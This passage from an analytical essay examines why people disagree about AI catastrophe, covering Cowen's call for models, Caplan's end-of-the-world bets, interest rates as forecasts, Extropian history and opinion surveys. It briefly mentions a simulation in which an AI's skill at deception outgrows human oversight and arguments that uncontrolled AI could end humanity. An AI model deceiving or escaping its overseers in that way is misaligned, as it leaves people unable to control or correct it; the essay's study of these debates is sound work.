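Cowen has also asked people who worry about AI catastrophe for a mathematical model. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), he said that they needed to make a more convincing case and were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that, as far as he could tell, about 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model of how the world is supposed to end. With COVID and climate change, people can inspect the models and test them against data. *Where's the foom?* quotes him on another occasion asking for a refereed paper in a leading science journal showing that the risk is fairly high.

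One person responded by building a small simulation in which alignment improved at first, then fell rapidly once the AI's skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee it. Cowen agreed that this was cool but not actual evidence, which seems right, since the programmer had chosen the assumptions. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that anyone could do much better. The commenter argued that ten million years ago, ground sloths lived on a different continent from chimpanzees and could have crushed one in a fight, so no model tested against data could have shown that the chimpanzees' descendants would threaten the sloths' descendants.

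Economists have since modeled the subject formally. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) analyzes a large set of scenarios and concludes that society invests far too little in AI safety. But it calculates how much risk would be acceptable in return for faster growth, not how large the risk is.

Asking for a model is reasonable, because writing one forces people to state their assumptions. But the request is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody could build a trustworthy model of them, whether AI was dangerous or safe, so the lack of a model would not be evidence either way.

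In an interview quoted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen says he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world. He still rates its abilities highly, and in April 2025 he called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence. Yet he had told Dwarkesh Patel in January that he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, because people and their institutions would be the main bottleneck. Over 40 years that would make the economy about a fifth larger than it would otherwise be, a large gain but far from explosive growth. Like Andreessen's similar claim about a messy world, the argument from slow adoption is less reassuring about an AI that acts without anyone's permission.

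### Caplan's end-of-the-world bets

Caplan, who has a long record of winning public bets, considers the fear of AI catastrophe fanciful. His *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms he and Yudkowsky agreed to in 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

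Paying first solves the problem that someone who bets on extinction could not collect after winning. It also means Caplan has to wait nearly 13 years for his money. An investment of $100 that earns a return of r a year above inflation grows to 100 × (1 + r)¹³ over that time.

| Annual return above inflation | Value of $100 after 13 years, in 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (roughly a ten-year inflation-linked US government bond in early 2017) | $107 |
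| 3% | $147 |
| 5.5% | $201 |
| 7% (roughly the long-run average for US shares) | $241 |

The bet therefore pays Caplan about 5.5 percent a year if the world survives, far more than a safe bond but somewhat less than shares have usually paid.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is effectively a loan to Yudkowsky at 5.5 percent above inflation, so the payment of $100 against $200 does not imply that he put the chance of doom by 2030 at 50 percent or more. An ordinary bank loan would also go unpaid after extinction, so if a bank offered him the same loan at 4 percent, he should take that instead, even if he were certain that the world would end in 2029. The probability of doom affects how much he should want to borrow, but not which lender he should choose. Caplan's side is similar, because a government bond would also be worthless to him after extinction. He says he regards the bet primarily as a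 prediction that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent.

The money was also too little to matter much to either of them. Yudkowsky had little reputation to gain either, because nobody would be alive to credit him if he were right. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to that end.

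*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, on much steeper terms. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. If Caplan wins, he will have doubled his money in less than four years, a return of at least 19 percent a year above inflation. He says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and argues that doomers would do so if they took their own view seriously.

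This is a fair point against anybody who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. But someone who puts it at 20 percent sees an 80 percent chance of having to repay the debt. Most lenders also want collateral or regular payments before 2030. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which concerns a similar bet, one participant could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10 percent interest and with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15 percent. And people who care a great deal about the future may prefer to spend money on preventing the catastrophe rather than on luxuries now.

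Caplan has made a more informative bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

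Karnofsky expects to gain on average if he puts the chance of either outcome above one in six. That threshold is somewhat higher if he expects to need the money less in a very rich world. Unlike Yudkowsky, he can collect in most of the cases where he is right. The bet provides little information about extinction in particular, because he would also win if the economy boomed.

### Interest rates as a forecast

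Interest rates can combine the opinions of many more people, with much more money at stake. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed this idea in an online essay. Cowen shared it in the Marginal Revolution post *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023), describing the three as "all favorite thinkers of mine". The academic version of their essay is *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

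The argument is that people have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, or if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract money. The prospect of either rapid growth or extinction should therefore raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, since growth might raise them while a risk of extinction would lower them.

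In its simplest form, the relation is:

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual risk of extinction, g is the annual growth of consumption per person, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. (Chow and colleagues include δ in ρ, but it is easier to see separately.) If ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, g is 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3 percent. An annual risk of 3 percent, or about 26 percent over a decade, raises r to 6 percent. If growth rose to 30 percent, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, r would be 31 percent even with no risk.

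The formula also applies roughly to Caplan's first bet. With the same impatience and growth, borrowing at 5.5 percent makes sense only if δ is above 2.5 percent a year, or about 28 percent over 13 years. That threshold is well below even odds, and it assumes the borrower can't get a cheaper loan.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts covering 89 countries. Real rates tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates were followed by faster growth. But the test has known exceptions. If AI makes future incomes much less certain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. People who care only about being richer than their neighbors would not save less if they expected everyone to get rich. And people might still save for new goods, such as a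 cure for aging, even if ordinary goods became very cheap. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

In the cases of envy and new goods, a risk of extinction would still raise rates. But nobody knows θ very precisely. Chow and colleagues put its usual values between 0.5 and 5, so with no risk and 2 percent growth, r could be anything from 2 to 11 percent. Changes in the rate are therefore more informative than its level.

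### What rates show in 2026

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, the real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. They concluded that, unless markets were badly mistaken, investors did not assign a high probability to either explosive growth or extinction for at least 30 to 50 years. By December 4, 2026, the ten-year real rate was 2.90 percent, up from 1.85 percent a year earlier, according to Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). In data going back to 2003, it had been higher only in the panic of late 2008 and on a few days in fall 2026.

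Rates have moved in the direction the theory predicts, but they remain far below 31 percent. In March 2026, with the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that investors did not seem very confident that 30 percent growth would come soon. He thought it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent growth. Cowen's half a percentage point would be even harder to detect.

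A modest chance of an extreme outcome is also hard to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump to 30 percent in the eighth year from now, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2 percent. With ρ = 1% and θ = 1, the ten-year rate rises only from 3 to about 3.6 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would add about one percentage point. The rates of 2026 are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect either outcome, but they can't show that investors have dismissed them.

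AI spending itself makes interest rates harder to interpret, because AI companies borrow to build data centers, and this borrowing can push rates up even if lenders expect nothing unusual to happen. 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, over twice their total for all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, with an expected US deficit of around 6 percent of national output.

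Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in long-term yields is due to AI. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent increase to it, mostly through expectations of growth, according to *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026). *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to the government deficit instead. In November AI shares fell sharply as investors worried about tighter rules for data centers, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that long-term yields barely moved. If AI were the main cause of the rise, yields should probably have fallen too, though a single week is weak evidence.

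Market reactions to AI news offer another way to separate the causes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

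Under the simple formula, this would mean that a better AI model makes investors expect slower growth or less risk of extinction, and neither is an obvious reaction. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of their income. Or investors may think AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Economic theory also does not settle whether AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy where people's share of the income from AI depends on how wealthy they are when it arrives. In that model, expecting AI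 raises interest rates substantially.

In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) applied a similar method to the long-run real interest rate, which has risen about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the rate's movements in the three days around each piece of news. Around AI releases, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about 20 percent of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Expectations may also shift gradually between releases, which this method would miss.

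### Why traders may not price extinction

Even a trader who is convinced that market prices understate the risk of extinction has little reason to correct them, because the trade pays off only if other investors come to agree early enough for the trader to spend the winnings. Suppose the 30-year real rate is 3 percent, and the trader thinks it should be 6 percent because of an extinction risk that other investors ignore. The natural trade is to bet against long-term bonds. If other investors come to agree, the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end will fall by about 59 percent, and the trader will profit. If they don't, the trader pays the cost of holding the position each year until everyone dies.

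Market prices are better evidence about how much growth investors expect than about extinction, because a trader who is right about rapid growth will be alive to profit from it.

Interest rates could reflect the risk of extinction even without clever traders, if enough ordinary people saved less because of it. But Caplan says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively, which may embarrass doomers but also weakens the interest-rate test as evidence against them. If people who expect the end of the world save much as before, their fear will hardly affect interest rates, so low rates are weak evidence that the fear is rare or mistaken.

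## How alike the two camps are, and whether individualism predicts less worry

Safety-minded technophiles count as an exception to cultural theory only if they are about as individualist as the skeptics, because a worldview that both camps share can't explain why only one of them is frightened. If the worried camp is less individualist, the theory may be right, and the two camps may merely share an interest in technology.

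Looking at famous people can't show whether individualism predicts less worry about AI, because libertarians who fear AI attract attention partly for being surprising. Famous people are still a reasonable place to start, because many of them once belonged to the same group.

### The Extropians

In the 1990s the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More co-founded, ran an email list for people who hoped that technology would let them live indefinitely. Its members included Hanson, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. *A double feature on the extropians* calls them "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging.) The piece also expresses surprise at how much of the modern debate about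 AI already appears in the list's archived messages from 1996.

In September 1998 Hanson got the list to examine the "singularity", an idea that the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. Hanson says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and then anyone could join in for two weeks.

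Hanson's and Yudkowsky's later positions were already recognizable in 1998. Hanson wanted to test claims about accelerating progress against ordinary economic measures, such as the growth of world output. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, quotes him as saying that he and More both disputed Vinge's timing. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied to Hanson that a useful debate had to be about how a specific AI would develop, because otherwise people were "battling analogies, which is basically unresolvable". When he and Hanson debated takeoff ten years later, they argued largely with analogies.

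Bostrom expected a superhuman machine to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could imagine a machine whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anybody would choose to build it.

Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky was then enthusiastic about superhuman AI and later changed his mind completely. Bostrom turned to existential risk, meaning threats of extinction or permanent ruin. *The misfit prodigy* reports that a donor named Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. According to institute lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner.

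More did not follow them. In January 2026 he and Yudkowsky debated online with two other veterans of the list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. More argued that everybody alive is dying of aging and that advanced AI could help save them, so not using it is also dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centers in countries that refused to comply, a remedy that seems especially hard for an individualist to accept.

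Cultural theory has trouble explaining why people who had read the same arguments on the same list for years ended up on opposite sides. Yudkowsky's change of mind is also hard to reconcile with Kahan's stable worldviews, unless Yudkowsky's worldview changed first. Rayner's emphasis on institutions fits Bostrom better, since he came to run an institute devoted to such dangers, but people also start institutes because they are already worried. Sandberg worked with Bostrom there, yet Mindplex seems to count him among the speakers who stressed the danger of *not* building AI.

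### One movement or several

*Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans, 2023) traces cryptocurrency, effective altruism, modern thinking about AI and "rationalism" (an online community devoted to better reasoning) back to the Extropians' list. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the stronger claim that transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) are one bundle of ideas with roots in eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for it. In their view, people who want to hurry toward superhuman AI and people who fear it have much the same picture of the future, in which AI brings either utopia or ruin.

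The grouping has some historical basis, since many of these people knew each other and still use the same vocabulary. But a common origin is weak evidence of a common opinion thirty years later. Many effective altruists joined to prevent malaria or help farm animals, and may never have heard of the Extropians. Even transhumanists disagreed about politics. In the exchange posted as *Superlative Summary* (2007), one participant agrees that libertarian ideologues are "frustrating and prevalent" in those circles, but denies sharing their ideology.

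The label puts More and Yudkowsky in the same category, so it can't help explain why they disagree about whether to fear AI.

### The proactionary principle

*The Proactionary Principle* (2004), by Max More, sets out the reasoning that many Extropians kept. It offers an alternative to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen also attacks. More argues that because the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, perhaps critical, to humanity, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to prove their case. He also asks people to estimate what they would lose by giving a technology up, and to deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

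More would consider restrictions if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity", and he wants them to be in proportion to it. In choosing between restrictive measures, he would put threats to human life first, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. More circulated a revision in November 2005, and a later version adds that decision makers should set a date for revisiting each decision.

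Econlib (2007) welcomed the principle in a post that also defended "blanket skepticism about supposedly impending disasters". One reader commented that some of the priority rules needed the words "other things being equal", or they could be dangerously misleading. For example, AI catastrophe ranks near the bottom of More's list because it is hypothetical and perhaps distant, but at the top because it would be deadly and irreversible. The list has no rule for weighing one ranking against the other.

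Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent could therefore accept nearly all of the principle and still want strict limits on AI, since the harm would be both probable and severe enough. That would not be true at a risk of one in a million. The principle makes the most difference when nobody knows the probability. In that case, More would let development continue until someone shows that the danger is significant, while a believer in precaution would delay it.

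In practice this favors going ahead with AI, because nobody can point to a past extinction as proof of the danger. The principle also explains why More emphasized aging in 2026. Aging is a known threat that kills most people in rich countries, so by his rules it takes priority over a hypothetical one.

### What technology founders believe

The Extropians were unusual, and most people who build technology were never among them. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed a much larger group in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*. In February 2017 they wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 responses, or 16 percent, and analyzed the roughly 600 from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires.

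About 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 percent Donald Trump. Nearly all favored same-sex marriage (96 percent), and large majorities wanted gun control (82 percent), higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83 percent), and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82 percent). But they sounded like Republicans on regulation. Most thought it was too hard to fire workers (82 percent), wanted labor unions to have less influence (74 percent), and opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company (70 percent).

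The researchers also asked respondents which of four combinations came closest to their view, and they asked donors to the two main parties the same question.

| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% |
| Regulate tightly without redistributing | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
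| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% |

Only 23.5 percent of founders said they would like to live in a society whose government provided nothing but defense and police, compared with 43.8 percent of Democrats and 62.5 percent of Republicans among the general public. By this measure, the typical founder was less libertarian than the typical voter, at least in 2017.

Founders' dislike of regulation does not seem to come only from the money it costs them. The researchers asked half of the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Founders almost unanimously approved of both (93 and 96 percent), while most members of the public, in both parties, thought the florists were being unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating finance, health insurance and oil, which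 were not their industries. Computer science students at Stanford were already less keen on regulation than biology students, although some of them no doubt expected to start companies.

These founders are hard to classify under cultural theory. Their views on race, gender and sexuality would make most of them egalitarians on Kahan's scale, and their faith in markets would make them individualists. But they also want the government to guarantee everyone's health care, which the theory does not expect of individualists. In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, the journalist Ferenstein suggests that optimism about the future unites their views. He contrasts them with politicians such as Bernie Sanders, whom he considers close to egalitarian in Kahan's sense. When asked to choose, 80 percent of the founders put economic growth ahead of policies that would increase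 equality but slow growth.

The survey is limited evidence about the two camps. The researchers asked about drones and self-driving cars but not about AI catastrophe, founders' politics may well have shifted since 2017, and founders are not a random sample of people who work on AI. The results are still useful evidence about the circles from which both camps draw many of their members. If hostility to regulation is normal there and support for a minimal state is not, then an entrepreneur who calls for strict rules on AI is going against a common attitude, but probably not abandoning a libertarian philosophy.

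### Individualism and support for AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, directly tested cultural theory on attitudes toward AI. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech as part of an online master's degree. Nearly all the students had a technical background and most had jobs in software, but only about 12 percent worked directly on AI.

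The researchers used four statements to measure each of four attitudes: individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and skepticism about technology. They then asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether people should use it, manage it carefully, and have the government regulate it. They repeated these questions for six uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing, and autonomous weapons.

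Individualism tended to predict more support for using AI, consistent with cultural theory. Egalitarianism did too, although it has been associated with less support for most technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may expect automated systems to weaken some of the hierarchies they dislike. Egalitarianism even predicted more support for autonomous weapons among the general public, though it predicted less among the students.

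A tendency to agree with survey statements may explain part of this. Kahan's short scales had proved unreliable in two small pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only statements that a strong individualist or egalitarian would agree with. Someone with that tendency would score high on both scales, and might also agree that AI is a good thing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dropping inattentive respondents made little difference, and people who agreed with the statements against technology supported AI less.

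The students were *less* individualist than the general public, by 0.53 standardized points. One point is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. If each group's scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would be less individualist than a randomly chosen adult about two times out of three. The students were also less skeptical of technology (by 0.51 points), less averse to risk (0.27) and more egalitarian (0.26).

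Yet the students supported the use of AI far more than the public did, by 1.17 points on a five-point scale. Individualism can't explain this gap, because the students were less individualist than the public. They also supported government regulation almost exactly as much as the public did, and were somewhat keener on "careful management". These students may be unusual, since over a third of people in the program were not US citizens or permanent residents. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that technical people like AI because they are individualists.

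Self-interest does not fully explain the students' opinions either. They were much more positive than the public about self-driving cars and automated labor, from which the industry hopes to profit. But they were slightly more doubtful that recommendation systems benefit society, even though technology companies already make a great deal of money from them.

### Reading the variance figures

To see how much the four attitudes matter, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fitted two versions of their statistical model to the public's answers, the smaller of which left out the attitudes' direct influence. The table gives the share of the variation in people's answers that each version accounts for. A share of 100 percent would mean the model predicted every answer exactly, and 0 percent that it did no better than guessing the average each time.

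| Question about AI | Without the four attitudes | With them | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it benefit me? | 13.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Will it benefit society? | 11.0% | 26.2% | 15.2 |
| Should people use it? | 46.1% | 47.0% | 0.9 |
| Should it have careful management? | 9.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Should the government regulate it? | 8.4% | 20.1% | 11.7 |

The model understates how much attitudes influence whether people want to use AI. Attitudes appear to add almost nothing on this question, but both versions of the model already include the benefits people expect from AI. Attitudes exert much of their influence by shaping those expectations, which in turn make people want to use it. The model also fits the answers about use rather badly, and the researchers advise caution with the figure for use.

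On the other questions, adding the four attitudes roughly doubles the share of variation the model explains, or more than doubles it, which is respectable for a survey. On the two questions about benefits, the attitudes added more than age, sex, race, education, income, politics and similar facts had explained together.

But individualism is just one of the four, and the published comparison does not separate it from the others. Skepticism about technology probably explains much of the differences in the table. One of the statements used to measure it is that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who agree with that are likely to be less happy about AI than everyone else. Individualism alone must therefore explain less than the table suggests, and perhaps much less.

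The study is also a poor test of who fears catastrophe. The researchers collected their data more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. None of their questions was about extinction or losing control of AI. A technology enthusiast who expected a later system to kill everyone could well have answered that AI is useful, that it benefits society and that people should use it to diagnose cancer, and the survey would have counted that person as a supporter.

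### Surveys since ChatGPT

More recent research gives cultural theory mixed support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. People who considered AI risky were more likely to want regulation, but political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

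This may not contradict the idea that people's politics determine how they react to AI, because the analysis compared people of different ideologies who perceived the *same* level of risk. According to cultural theory, politics affects people's reactions by changing how much risk they perceive, so holding perceived risk constant could hide that effect.

A second part of the survey mostly avoids this problem. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of imaginary policies that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it favored safety. This time they compared left and right without holding perceived risk constant, and ideology still did not matter. This is fairly good evidence that regulating AI had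 not become a left-right issue across these countries as a whole.

The survey is weaker evidence about individualism. The left-right scale mixes views on markets with views on religion, nation and family, and it means different things in Brazil and China. A libertarian and a religious conservative may both place themselves on the right, even though they disagree about how much authority the state should have. An effect in the United States could also disappear in a seven-country average. Like most surveys on the subject, it measured what people want governments to do rather than whether they expect a catastrophe.

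*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern about AI in the United States was related to whether people favored precaution or unrestricted innovation, as well as to their trust in science, their experience with chatbots and their gender. The first of these is close to the disagreement between More and the people he was criticizing, so More's principle does seem to correspond to a real division in public opinion. But someone who thinks that innovation in general needs no restrictions has already taken a partial position on AI, so the result is less informative than it would be if attitudes to, for example, rent control predicted fear of AI equally well.

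Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* used a poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries and found that people in more individualist countries perceived less risk in daily life, even after allowing for their personal experience of harm. This fits cultural theory, but the study was not about AI.

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) expected a similar pattern when they analyzed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's release in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people in individualist countries joined the discussion earlier, as predicted, but were more negative about ChatGPT. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to tweet early and favorably, while those who wrote for a living joined later and were more skeptical.

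We can't infer much about individualists as people from either result, because both studies give each country a single score. A country can be individualist on average even if its critics of AI are the least individualist people in it. The score that Rauchfleisch and colleagues used also comes from a different theory, in which individualism mainly means having loose ties to family and other groups. Tweets can also be negative about AI without expressing fear of it, such as a complaint that ChatGPT writes bad poetry.

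### How much a worldview can explain

Critics of cultural theory have long complained that worldviews explain only a small part of what people fear. Even the higher correlations in the study that Tansey and O'Riordan cite, at 0.34, explain only about 12 percent of the variation. In the 2021 survey, four attitudes together added a similar amount, 12 to 15 points.

Suppose that individualism and lack of worry about AI had a correlation of 0.34, and that both followed bell curves. Among the more individualist half of the population, 61 percent would worry less than the median person and 39 percent would worry more. In the less individualist half, the proportions would be reversed. This difference would be useful to a pollster, but it would make a guess about one particular libertarian's opinion only a little more accurate than a coin flip.

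Defenders of the theory reply, among other things, that questionnaires are imprecise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the measures of worldview and worry each had a reliability of 0.70, about the minimum that Kahan reports for his scales, an observed correlation of 0.34 would correspond to a true one of about 0.49. Worldviews would then explain 24 percent of the variation instead of 12. This correction is standard and reasonable, but it still leaves about three quarters of the variation to other causes.

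They can also say that researchers often test only part of the theory. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that their scales do not measure hierarchy or fatalism separately, and that they looked at individualism and egalitarianism one at a time. Kahan found his largest differences over climate change between opposite combinations of the two, which a study that never compares those combinations could miss. However, the founders in the 2017 survey mostly seem to be egalitarian individualists, the group about which Kahan's theory makes its least dramatic predictions.

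Their best reply may be that a tendency that is weak across the population can be strong among extreme cases, and the best-known skeptics are far from average. With a correlation of 0.34, about 77 percent of people whose individualism is two standard deviations above the mean (roughly the top 2 percent) would worry less than the average person.

The remaining 23 percent would worry more than average. In a country with 250 million adults, that comes to more than a million strong individualists with above-average fear of AI. A handful of well-known libertarians who expect catastrophe is therefore consistent with this modest version of the theory, and is a problem only for the bolder version, which holds that people's politics are enough to predict what they fear.

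## Where the arguments of optimists and pessimists part

More individualistic people seem to worry only slightly less about AI, so most of the disagreement between skeptics and safety-minded technophiles needs another explanation. There are at least four possible ones.

The two camps may simply make different forecasts because they have different beliefs about causes. Andreessen thinks people will control what they build, while Yudkowsky thinks they probably won't, and much of what they say about regulation follows from that. If so, their arguments should ultimately rest on claims about how AI or society works, and good evidence about those claims should change minds on both sides, whatever their politics.

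The worldview explanation is that optimists' and pessimists' shared enthusiasm for technology hides an older disagreement, perhaps about who should have authority over whom. If so, people's opinions about AI should correlate with their opinions on unrelated subjects, and should change depending on which remedy is proposed alongside a warning.

Optimists and pessimists may instead expect much the same future but judge it differently. E/acc's founders, for example, say they have no allegiance to biological life. If this explanation is right, we should find that both camps give similar odds of machines replacing people but disagree about whether that would be a loss.

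Finally, people may believe what suits their income, their status or their friends. If so, their opinions will change when they switch employers, sell their shares or join a different social circle.

All four explanations can be partly true, and one can underlie another. For example, a venture capitalist might find a causal claim more convincing than they should because of a financial interest, but someone who analyzed their arguments would find only the causal claim.

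### Where podcast guests first disagree

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for where arguments about AI first diverge. They used long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. An expanded version from September 2026 covers 493 episodes.

The researchers treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, and they use language models for nearly all the work of finding that chain. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarize what a guest said about AI and break the summary into premises. A third model compares their answers and decides the final version. The models also add any unstated premise required for the guest's conclusion to follow. Each premise then gets one of five labels: fact, forecast, cause, definition or value.

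On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared almost every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and listed the conflicts between the premises in each pair. A conflict counted as a "root" if it didn't depend on an earlier conflict. For example, if two guests disagree about whether to pause AI only because they disagree about whether anyone can control it, only the disagreement about control is a root.

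Common types of premise will often be the root of a disagreement by chance. If two arguments contain 20 premises between them and five are about causes, we would expect a quarter of their root disagreements to be about causes. The researchers averaged this share over 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments to get the expected shares in the table.

| Type of premise | Example from the podcast | Expected share of roots | Actual share, 2026 version | Actual share, 2025 version |
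|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A more capable AI can do more harm | 28.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% |
| Forecast | Human-level AI will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Fact | Companies train AI on computers connected to the internet | 38.6% | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Value | The destruction of humanity would be bad | 16.6% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Definition | "Existential risk" means that humanity is destroyed | 5.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |

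Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but only about two-fifths of the premises. Guests seldom disagreed about present facts. This is what the forecast explanation predicts, and it is evidence against the view that the two camps mainly want different things.

The 7,477 pairs are not independent, since they reuse the same 193 conclusions. When the researchers allowed for this, the excess was between 6 and 17 percentage points for causal roots and between 11 and 19 for forecasts, and the shortfall for values was between 3 and 8. All three differences therefore remain, although a guest who drew several conclusions still counts more than once.

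Values account for 16.1 percent of all conflicts, including those that are not roots, which is almost exactly what chance would produce. So guests did disagree about values, but those disagreements more often followed from something else. The share of values among the roots rose from 1.2 percent in the 2025 version to 11.1 percent in 2026, after the researchers added episodes and revised their procedure, including by allowing a pair to have several roots. The findings on causes, forecasts and facts barely changed between versions, so they deserve more confidence than the finding on values.

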